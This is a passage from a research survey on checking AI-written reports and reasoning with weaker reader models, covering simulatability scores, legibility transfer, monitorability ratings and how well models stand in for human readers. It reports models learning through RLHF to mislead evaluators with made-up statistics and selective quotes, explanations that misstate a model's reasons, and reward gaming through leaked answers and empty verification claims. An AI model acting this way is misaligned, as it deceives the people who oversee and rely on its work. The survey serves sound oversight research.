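The generator should not see the questions in advance. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested this with documents cut to a quarter of their sentences. One method chose the sentences to suit a known question, and the shortened texts were then tested on that question and on hidden ones that had played no part in the choice. On MultiRC, a collection of paragraphs with several questions each, the method beat a random choice of sentences on the known question but gave no average benefit on the hidden ones, because gains on those that relied on the same evidence were offset by losses on those that relied on other evidence. On two other collections the hidden questions gained too, so the harm depends on how much the questions have in common. LLMLingua-2, a general compression tool, produced texts of the same length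 that did better on the hidden questions in two comparisons, with 81.3% correct each time against 66.5% and 77.7%.

### Predicting the generator's behaviour from its explanation

Suppose a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation was misleading, even though the answer about dolphins was right. The example comes from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and the test is counterfactual because it uses a changed version of the original case.

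This design gives evidence about whether a text accurately describes what the generator did, as well as whether it is legible, because a clear but false account of the generator's reasons should lead to wrong predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes an explanation's generality, or how far it lets a reader predict new cases at all, from its precision, or how often those predictions are right.

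*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) splits the procedure into two phases. The reader model first receives the original question, the generator's answer and the changed question, and predicts how the generator will answer the changed question. It then predicts again with the explanation added. The reader can draw on general knowledge in both phases, so any difference between its two predictions comes from the explanation.

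Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the difference as a share of the room for improvement. If *A*₀ is the reader model's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, then

normalized simulatability gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

A rise from 70% to 80% gives 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. A negative value means that the explanations misled the reader model.

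Researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients whose descriptions differed in one or two details. Averaged over five reader models, the gains in prediction from reading the explanations ranged from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five reader models to a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

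To test whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was consistent, and they take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain remained, so a good score is weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasons.

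Leaked answers matter most when the reader model has to predict the answer that the explanation was written for, as in the study by Hase and colleagues. Even explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other. The researchers therefore ran the reader model three times: with the question and the explanation, with the question alone, and with the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. They then calculated the average gain over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two averages equal weight:

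leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking).

If 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10, the plain average is a gain of 14 points, but the adjusted score is 5. In the experiments, the reader model predicted 93.7% of answers correctly with one model's explanations, yet the adjusted score was −15.8, mainly because the explanations that didn't leak were misleading. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats a criticism that very frequent leakage can overwhelm the correction. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining three.

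The choice of reader model can reverse the result of the test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their behaviour and tested the explanations with five reader models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The trained explanations helped the weak readers and hurt the strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong. A developer who had tested only with a weak reader would have concluded that the training worked.

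Simulatability also works best when there are few possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* points out that a reader may correctly infer that a summary of the 2024 Olympics opening will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's exact words. For a report on finished work, it makes more sense to ask about the work itself. For example, the shop could ask its reader model to predict what the new software will do if a request times out twice, which the report only implies.

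### Finishing a problem from part of the reasoning

A third design cuts off a piece of reasoning partway and has a weaker model finish it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, applied it to reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The main reader models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion.

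1. The researchers kept a trace for this test only if its final answer was correct.
2. They cut it after every third sentence.
3. The reader model received the problem and the trace up to the cut, presented as the start of its own reply, and continued from there.
4. The researchers compared its final answer with the known one.

This took about 6.4 million runs of the reader models. The first score, first-order transfer utility, measures how often the reader model succeeds, averaged over the length of the trace. The researchers divided each trace into 50 bins, each covering 2% of its length. If *a*ᵦ is the reader model's accuracy on the cuts in bin *b*, and *n* bins contain a cut, then

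first-order transfer utility = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵦ.

The second score concerns the earliest cut from which the reader model succeeds. If *p*ᵦ is the share of traces whose first success falls in bin *b*, then

second-order transfer utility = −Σ *p*ᵦ log *p*ᵦ.

This is the Shannon entropy of the first successes, a measure of how widely they are spread.

In a simplified case with four bins, a trace has 12 sentences, and the reader model fails after three and six sentences but succeeds after nine and twelve. Its first-order score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 50%. If eight such traces have four first successes in the second bin, two in the third and two in the fourth, the second-order score is 1.5 bits using logarithms to base 2, or 75% of the two-bit maximum for four bins. The score would be zero if all eight fell in the same bin, whether the first or the last, so it is hard to interpret without the first-order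 score. The second-order score also had a rank correlation of −0.91 with trace length. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when they are reversed.) One likely reason is that a long trace has more cuts near its start, so a lucky guess can produce an early success.

### Which models' reasoning transferred

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12, with an average of 81% across the three datasets. It ranked 11th on first-order transfer. The results on mathematics show the pattern:

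| Model | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | First-order transfer | Rank of 12 | Rank without leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% | 1 | 6 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% | 3 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 52.8% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 610 | 40.1% | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% | 11 | 12 |

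Across all the models and datasets, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer was −0.39. Longer traces transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68, but controlling for length barely changed the correlation between accuracy and transfer (−0.37). GPT-OSS-120B's short traces seem to leave out steps that only a strong model can supply.

Part of the negative correlation with accuracy may arise because the test uses only problems that the generator solved. A model that solves more of the hard problems may therefore give its reader model harder ones to work on. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kimi-K2 solved 93% of the mathematics problems and still came first. With only 12 models in the test, the correlation may not hold for accurate models in general.

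The last column of the table accounts for leaked answers. Roytburg and colleagues built detectors to find where each trace first stated its answer, typically about 87% of the way through. They then dropped every attempt in which the reader model had been given that part of the trace. Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on mathematics and from second to ninth on science, so much of its apparent clarity came from stating the answer. The rankings otherwise stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.81 between the old and new scores. The detectors were imperfect, especially on the law questions, so some leaks probably remained.

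Traces with wrong answers provide another test of whether reader models merely copy. If they did, the generators whose traces helped most when right should do the most harm when wrong. Instead, the generators kept much the same ranking, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81, although transfer fell by 33 points on average. Reader models recovered from a faulty start more often when the generator's reasoning generally transferred well.

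The ranking also stayed similar with larger reader models, but the generators' scores were closer together when the reader model was more capable. On a subset of the mathematics problems, scores ranged from 49% to 75% with Phi-3-Mini. They ranged from 83% to 98% with Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons at length and solves far more problems unaided. Generators built on Qwen rose an average of two places in the mathematics ranking when the reader was a larger Qwen model, which is a reason to choose a reader model from a different family than the generators.

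Roytburg and colleagues gave their reader models the problem along with the partial trace. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, withheld the problem so that the reader models could not solve it themselves and ignore the reasoning. They also scored agreement with the generator's answer, right or wrong, which separates following the reasoning from getting the right result. But withholding the problem penalizes reasoning that relies on it, even though a real reader would have it.

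Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. Rewarding correct answers made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, even when versions of similar accuracy were compared, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to find new ways of solving them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that learning a new kind of task makes the language drift. Three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for that, but the result fits the complaints about models trained for increasingly difficult work.

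### Following a step and checking a fact

Finding a mistake in an argument is a different skill from finishing a correct one, so Roytburg and colleagues also used their small models as verifiers. Each verifier saw a problem with a complete trace and answered yes or no to whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces contained an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted and carried through to the final answer. Others were natural failures on problems that most of the models got wrong.

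On mathematics, better transfer went with higher verifier precision, the share of rejected traces that really were wrong. With Phi-3-Mini as the verifier, the rank correlation between transfer and precision across generators was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Controlling for length reduced these to 0.84 and 0.48.

The evidence on false passes is weaker. Phi-3-Mini caught a larger share of the wrong mathematics traces when they came from generators with high transfer scores. Llama-3.2-1B caught a smaller share of the inserted errors, but it judged those traces less accurately than chance. On the law questions with inserted errors, transfer predicted Phi-3-Mini's precision (0.82) but not the share of errors it caught (−0.32). A developer who used transfer to choose a generator could expect fewer needless rewrites, but could be less sure that the verifier would miss fewer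 mistakes.

On the science questions, even the link with precision disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, with the correlation for inserted errors falling from 0.77 to −0.09. Phi-3-Mini's verdicts on these questions were only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, at 57% for inserted errors and 54% for natural ones. It caught none of Kimi-K2's natural errors, although Kimi-K2 had the second-highest transfer score on science.

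The likely reason is that a reader can follow a step without being able to check the fact behind it. Suppose a trace states that ethanol boils at 88 °C and concludes that it is still liquid at 85 °C. The conclusion follows, and a small model could easily carry on from there. But ethanol boils at about 78 °C, and a model that doesn't know this can't detect the error from the text. In mathematics, by contrast, a verifier can often redo the calculation from what is on the page. A correct science trace may even transfer well because it supplies facts that the reader model lacks and therefore can't verify. Similarly, the shop owner can follow a report that says the payment service ignores duplicate order numbers, but can't tell from the report whether that is true.

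Roytburg and colleagues also compared transfer with the scores of three reward models, which rate a model's outputs during training. On 1,761 problems that all 12 generators had solved, the correlations were close to zero, so training on those scores would do little to make a generator's reasoning more usable by a weaker model.

The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations and don't establish that raising a generator's transfer score would make its errors easier to catch. Most commercial models hide their full reasoning, so the results cover only models whose traces are available. The researchers didn't test human readers, and what helps a model with a few billion parameters may not help a person. Reasoning traces also differ from finished reports, which a generator writes for someone else to read.

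### Training on transfer

A transfer score can also serve as a training reward. Hase and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2020. They trained models to write explanations that helped a reader model predict the answer, and penalized explanations that gave the answer away. In one case the share of explanations that gave it away fell from about 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in the score adjusted for such leaks was statistically significant.

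*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) used the unfinished-problem design. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked through a mathematics problem, and the system cut off its reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. A fixed reader model with three billion parameters then finished the solution. The generator earned 1 if the reader reached the right answer, 0.1 if the generator's own answer was right, and a further reward for correct formatting.

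Average accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after training on correct answers alone. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy increased from 80.2% to 83.8%. On the harder AIME 2024, average accuracy increased from 11.6% to 14.8%. The reader model added about 7% to the computation for each training step, but the generator needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. The method therefore had no legibility tax in these runs, unlike the training by Kirchner and colleagues.

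In other runs, the transfer reward did lower accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, average accuracy was 45.0% with the transfer reward and 50.0% with ordinary training, although the transfer reward did better when only the most common of 64 answers was scored. Replacing the Qwen reader model with a Llama model of similar size lowered the Qwen generator's average accuracy to 74.0%, below that of ordinary training.

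Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on how far a model drifts from human language also limits the reward it can expect. This does not establish that such a tradeoff is inevitable for readable reasoning, because their definition of drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. A model that became more certain of the right answer would count as drifting even if it reasoned in the same words as before. The theorem also doesn't specify how much a given limit would reduce the reward, so it is compatible with the gains that Lee and colleagues found.

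It is less certain that the reward made the reasoning clearer. The generator could also earn the reward by stating the answer earlier, because the reward does not distinguish a useful argument from a leaked answer. Lee and colleagues measured the improvement in transfer with the same reader model that had supplied the reward, so the generator may partly have learned to suit that model. Sullivan and Koller's results support this concern. They trained several copies of each model on the same problems with different random seeds, and the Llama and Gemma copies rewarded for correct answers found one another's reasoning harder to follow than copies trained by imitation did. If even near-identical models can become harder for one another to follow, success with one reader model is weak evidence of success with another. Lee and colleagues did not test the reasoning on people.

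## Whether a model's understanding predicts a person's

A reader model stands in for a person, so a pass from it is useful only to the extent that the two agree. OpenAI's trial with contractors suggested that people find solutions easier to check if a small model can check them, but it covered only school mathematics. Few studies directly compare models with people on finished reports about work. There is more evidence on reasoning traces, exam questions and news articles, and most of it suggests that models understand text more easily than people do.

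### Ratings by models and by people

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that has a model score a reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. In one of the prompt's examples, a complete German solution to an English question scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

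To test the prompt, the researchers damaged good traces by encoding them, replacing words with nonsense or removing steps. The scores fell as expected, with legibility dropping to half the maximum or less. But the researchers did not compare the scores with those of a panel of human readers. Their test shows that the rater detects gibberish and missing steps, but not that it would detect the kind of dense, grammatical prose people complained about in 2026.

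When GPT-OSS-120B solved difficult problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its reasoning 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. But GPT-OSS-120B came 11th of 12 when Roytburg and colleagues tested whether small models could continue its reasoning. A strong rater may fill in a missing step without detecting that it is missing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability implicitly determines which steps a trace can skip without losing marks for coverage.

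The same rater gave DeepSeek-R1's traces 99.2% for legibility. People were much less impressed in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a study of four groups of 25 people recruited online. Each group saw five questions about overlapping events, with answers and one kind of reasoning, and rated the reasoning on a five-point scale.

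| Reasoning shown | "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of those traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Short correct traces built by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The gap between 99.2% and 3.46 out of 5 shows that a near-perfect rating from a model is compatible with a poor one from people. It does not measure the rater's error, because the two studies used different problems and the rater was instructed not to mark a trace down for wrong turns or unnecessary length. These may be what tired the human readers.

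Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of reasoning. Three of the four became most accurate when trained on R1's own traces, the kind that people rated worst. R1 also came third of 12 on mathematics in the transfer test. A developer who chose text by its usefulness to small models might therefore choose text that people find exhausting. The participants only gave ratings, and nobody tested whether those who saw the tidier versions understood more.

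*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) compared people's and a model's ratings of the same science news articles for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The correlation between their scores was only 0.19.

### Simulated students beside real ones

Exam questions allow a firmer comparison, because testing bodies know how many students got each one wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 4,183 questions from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. The researchers showed 21 models each question with its answer and asked how difficult it was. The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and the students' results was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34.

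The models then took the exams themselves. For 70% of the medical questions that students had found hardest, more than 90% of the models answered correctly. The share was 22% on the Cambridge tests, which are more relevant to a reader model because their answers depend on a passage. Questions that students found easy but most models got wrong made up at most 1.3% of any exam. Reader models like these would therefore miss many of the difficulties people have, though they would rarely have trouble with text that people find easy.

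Telling a model to act like a weak student barely helped. GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing questions correctly without a role and 97.8% when playing a weak student. Averaging its difficulty estimates across several student roles raised its correlation with real difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a related problem in which simulated students vary too little. If nearly all of them answer a question correctly, their results can't show whether real students would find it easy or hard.

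A smaller, more encouraging body of evidence suggests that a model can sometimes recognize which questions are hard for people even when it can answer them easily. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were good at classifying the difficulty of reading questions, even though they outscored the human participants on several subtests.

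Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had ten open models simulate classrooms of students. Each class had 25% of its students at the lowest of four levels, 35% at the next, 25% at the third and 15% at the highest. For each of 631 mathematics questions, the researchers compared the share of simulated students who answered correctly with results from a national assessment. The best correlations were 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth, well above what the models achieved when asked directly how many students would answer correctly.

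The paper also reports that models weaker at mathematics predicted real students better. The eighth-grade figures make this less clear:

| Model playing the class | Questions it solves as itself | Correlation with real eighth-graders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.62 |

Among these three Gemma models, those that were better at mathematics were also better at predicting students. Llama solved nearly as many problems as the largest Gemma but was far worse at predicting students. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its mathematical ability, so a developer can't assume that a weaker model will resemble a weaker reader.

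### A reader model that can forget

Real readers forget much of what they read, and they know when they don't know an answer. Soós and colleagues built both traits into a simulated reader and compared it with 30 science and engineering undergraduates. The students answered six questions on each of 30 research topics, then read a news article, an abstract or a social media post about the research, and answered the questions again without looking back.

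The researchers started with a model that simply answered, then added four features in turn:

- a mixture of five reader types, in the proportions found among the students
- a memory step, in which the model writes down what it would remember and then answers from those notes alone
- an "I do not know" option
- a final draw, in which the model gives a probability for every option and the program picks one at random in those proportions

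They measured the mismatch between the students' and the model's shares of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers. A mismatch of zero means the shares are identical.

| Simulated reader | Mismatch over all answers | Mismatch question by question | Correlation with what students learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 4.95 | 5.10 | −0.06 |
| + reader types | 4.90 | 4.98 | −0.04 |
| + memory step | 4.61 | 4.18 | 0.07 |
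| + "I do not know" | 0.38 | 3.65 | 0.27 |
| + random draw | 0.02 | 1.93 | 0.26 |

By the end, the simulated reader was right, wrong and unsure almost exactly as often as the students, but often on different questions. The last step nearly eliminated the overall mismatch but did not improve the correlation. The researchers had tuned the simulator to the same group of students, so the overall match is less impressive. For a check before release, the question-by-question result matters more, because the developer needs to know whether people will understand the particular report being released.

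A simulated reader whose results match people's only weakly on individual texts may still be useful for choosing among many. The researchers generated several news articles for each abstract, kept those from which the simulated reader learned something, and trained a generator on them. In a second human study, readers of the new generator's articles achieved 78% of their possible improvement, compared with 72% for a strong rival system. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the raw gain in correct answers did not differ reliably. The rival was an agent-based system using the same underlying model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself rather than the filter.

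### What reading times show

Another way to compare models with people is to see whether they find the same words unexpected. Researchers record how long people spend on each word and compare this with the word's surprisal, which a language model calculates as

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | preceding words).

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024. People tend to take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

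Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, calculated surprisal with 17 models, from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved a prediction of reading times that already accounted for word length and position. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In all three model families, the larger the model, the less its surprisal helped. The larger models especially underestimated the time people spent on names, nouns and adjectives, probably because they had learned from so much text that few such words were unexpected.

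In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards. The amount of training text seemed to cause most of the later decline in accuracy, and a model also needed a minimum size to predict reading times at all.

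Limiting memory seemed to be another way to make models more human-like. People quickly forget the exact words of a sentence, but a language model has access to all of them. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) found in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* that restricting this access improved the fit to human reading. Clark and colleagues cite that work in explaining why models and people process language differently.

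Later results are less favourable. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tested several memory limits in small models on six collections of reading times. None of the limits fit significantly better than an ordinary model, and strict cut-offs after a few words fit significantly worse. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, gave models a memory that faded with distance. When this memory included a short buffer of perfectly remembered words, the models learned language better but predicted reading times worse.

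These findings give some reason to prefer a reader model trained on less text, but they do not identify a suitable size. The small readers that Roytburg and colleagues used were trained on far more than two billion tokens, and a model whose training stopped at two billion would probably be unable to answer questions about a report. Weakening a model also does not always make it more like a human reader. Among the very small models that Bu and colleagues trained, those that predicted text better also matched human reading times better.

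Reading time is also a poor measure of comprehension. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) distinguishes reading ease, which can be measured through eye movements, from comprehension, which has to be tested with questions. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that simple statistics about single words and word pairs predicted reading times better than statistics about longer sequences. The average first look at a word lasts less than 250 milliseconds, and they argue that this is too short to reflect a full understanding of the preceding text. A model could therefore predict reading times accurately without predicting whether readers will understand the text.

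Reading-time models may still be useful alongside comprehension questions. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* trained a small model on eye movements, mainly from 360 people reading newspaper articles. Such a model could flag passages that are slow to read in a report that a reader model had passed.

### Too much knowledge, too little, and shared habits

Suppose a hospital tells patients, "Hold metformin for 48 hours after the scan." A model trained on medical text interprets "hold" as "stop taking", but a patient might think it means "keep taking". If the question is "What should the patient do with the metformin after the scan?", the model answers correctly and the instructions pass. Giving the same question to a copy of the model that has not seen the instructions would not expose the problem, because that copy might well fail. The instructions did help the model, but only because it had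 already learned what "hold" means in a hospital.

A reader model that knows too little causes the opposite problem. *JRE-L* (2025) describes a system for writing science journalism in which a smaller model plays the general reader. It takes notes on the article, and an editor model uses mistakes in the notes to suggest changes. This design is sensible if the audience knows little about the subject. In a report for database engineers, the same reader would flag passages the engineers understand, and the generator would add explanations they have to skip. The simulated reader in *KnowledgeGain* erred in the same way on social media posts, answering "I do not know" more often than the students did.

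Models may also share conventions that people don't. In one coding session that Clark and colleagues recorded, Claude Opus 5 used the phrase "verified red against the original" four times. The phrase presumably meant that the tests had failed on the old code, as they should have. Another Claude model might understand this immediately, but a person who has never heard a failing test called "red" would not. Clark and colleagues also found that style varied considerably between model families, so a model from another family is more likely to notice such phrases.

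Using a checker from a different model family does not remove the problem. Li and colleagues found that the more capable models agreed with one another about difficulty more than they agreed with students, even when the models came from different developers. Emmons and colleagues repeated their ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash in case Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own output, and the scores were similar. But both raters are Gemini models, so this could not rule out a shared preference. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* gives another reason for caution. Rewrites by language models were more predictable in context than the human originals, which normally speeds reading, but their predicted reading times per word were longer, partly because they used longer and rarer words.

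### The same text for different readers

A model may agree well with readers on average but poorly with those who most need the check. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with 96 people who read hospital discharge summaries. They told GPT-4 to answer questions about the summaries as a patient with a given background, then measured how often its answers matched those of people with that background. The answers matched 88% of the time for people with a college degree and 72% for people without one.

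Other details in the prompt had erratic effects. GPT-4 agreed with the men 97% of the time when it answered as a man, but with the women only 44% of the time when it answered as a woman. Each figure comes from eight questions about each of four summaries, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the large difference is a reason not to rely on describing an audience in the prompt until someone has compared the model's answers with that audience's.

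Making a text simpler or shorter doesn't guarantee that people will understand more. The results from the 30 students in *KnowledgeGain* show what they gave up by reading less:

| What the students read | Average reading time | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 168 seconds | 80% |
| Abstract | 92 seconds | 75% |
| Social media post | 36 seconds | 49% |

The posts were quick to read but left out much of the material the questions covered. The articles were written more plainly than the abstracts but took nearly twice as long to read, and the difference in how much the students learned was not statistically significant. The study did not include people without scientific training, who might have struggled with the abstracts and gained much more from the articles.

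A simple text may also fail to tell readers what they need to know. .txtlab's *What Experts Say vs. What People Hear* (2026) introduces a project on advice for people recovering from a stroke. A doctor's instructions can be accurate and fairly clear but leave out whether the patient will be able to return to work. A patient may also fully understand an exercise plan but believe they can't follow it at home. The project has not yet produced results, but its examples show a limit of comprehension tests. If the doctor alone writes the questions, the test measures only whether the patient understood what the doctor wanted to say.

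So the questions have to suit a particular reader. The engineer who maintains the shop's software needs to know how it recognizes a repeated order, while the owner needs to know whether it is safe to switch the fix on. The same report might pass with the engineer's questions and fail with the owner's, and both results could be correct.

### Calibrating a reader model against people

The surest way to find out whether a reader model resembles its audience is to give both the same texts and questions. A developer could do this as follows:

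1. Recruit people from the intended audience, such as shop owners if shop owners will read the reports.
2. Collect real drafts from the current generator, including confusing ones, because a set of good drafts can't reveal false passes.
3. Ask each person the questions before and after reading, with "I do not know" as an option.
4. Have several people read each draft, and measure how well they agree with one another.
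5. Give the reader model the same drafts and questions under the same conditions.
6. Adjust its prompt, its memory or the choice of model on half of the drafts, then measure agreement on the other half.

Suppose people and a reader model answer 200 questions about a set of drafts, and the developer records whether most of the people got each one right.

| | Most people right | Most people wrong |
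|---|---|---|
| Reader model right | 135 | 45 |
| Reader model wrong | 5 | 15 |

The reader model and people agree on 150 of the 200 questions, or 75%, which is only 10 more than if the model had answered every question correctly. The reader model failed to flag 45 of the 60 questions that people got wrong, a false-pass rate of 75%, but raised a false alarm on only 5 of the 140 that people could answer, or about 4%. The developer should report these two rates separately, because the overall agreement doesn't show how far apart they are.

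People do not always agree with one another either. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which compares models' and people's emotional responses to Chinese literary texts, accounts for this by comparing each reader with the rest of the group. The same method would work here. If one shop owner's results match those of the other owners 80% of the time, a reader model that reaches 78% has little room for improvement. If the owners' results match only 60% of the time, the drafts may suit some owners and not others, and the developer may need more than one reader model or more than one version of the report.

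A reader model would be useful here if it failed on the same questions as the shop owner, even if its answers sounded stilted. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews ways of validating simulated people, some of which ask raters to tell model-written text from human text. Passing such a test would not be enough, because a reader model could fool every rater and still understand sentences that the shop owner does not.

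The calibration also goes out of date. A new generator may confuse people in ways the old drafts did not, and an updated reader model may understand phrases its predecessor misread. The developer would then have to test new drafts on the panel again. Testing people is expensive, but a calibrated reader model can screen thousands of reports between panels.

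## What checkers pass that they should reject

Testing a reader model against shop owners shows how often it passes reports that the owners can't follow. But the owners would also pass some reports that are easy to follow but misleading. A verifier is supposed to catch these, but it has weaknesses too. Most false passes fall into four kinds, and one report can contain all four.

| Kind of false pass | Example from the shop | Why a checker accepts it |
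|---|---|---|
| Clear and wrong | "Refunds switch to the new method on Friday." The release is on Monday. | The meaning is plain and nothing in the draft contradicts it |
| Clear, but leaves out what matters | "No customer has paid twice since noon." The shop has had no orders since noon. | The statement is true, and no question asks about orders |
| Form that pleases the checker | Under the heading "Verification", the report has only the words "All checks complete." | It looks like reports that are usually sound |
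| Error shared by generator and checker | "The payment service remembers order numbers for a week." It deletes them after a day. | Both models learned the same outdated fact |

A reader model can rightly pass the sentence about Friday, since the model tests only whether the text is clear. Asking how many orders the new software has handled would expose the omission, but somebody has to think of that question.

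### What people accept after training on approval

People also pass outputs they should reject, and a generator can learn to cause these errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model imitates human judgments.

One generator read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on users' preferences between chatbot replies. A second generator wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers used these tests as a substitute for human approval because programmers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests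 of their own.

People then judged outputs from before and after the training. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments about passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
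| Preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests of a program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators did not seem to try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and slightly more time than before on the programs.

One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals. The trained generator defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". That evaluator had understood the argument, and could probably have passed a comprehension test on it, but the argument hadn't informed them about the passage. In other cases the generator quoted real fragments that favoured the wrong answer and ignored the rest of the text. On programming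 tasks, the wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Their logic was also more tangled, so evaluators gave up on following the code and relied on those tests.

These readers were hurried, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. But people who use a model to save time are often in a hurry too.

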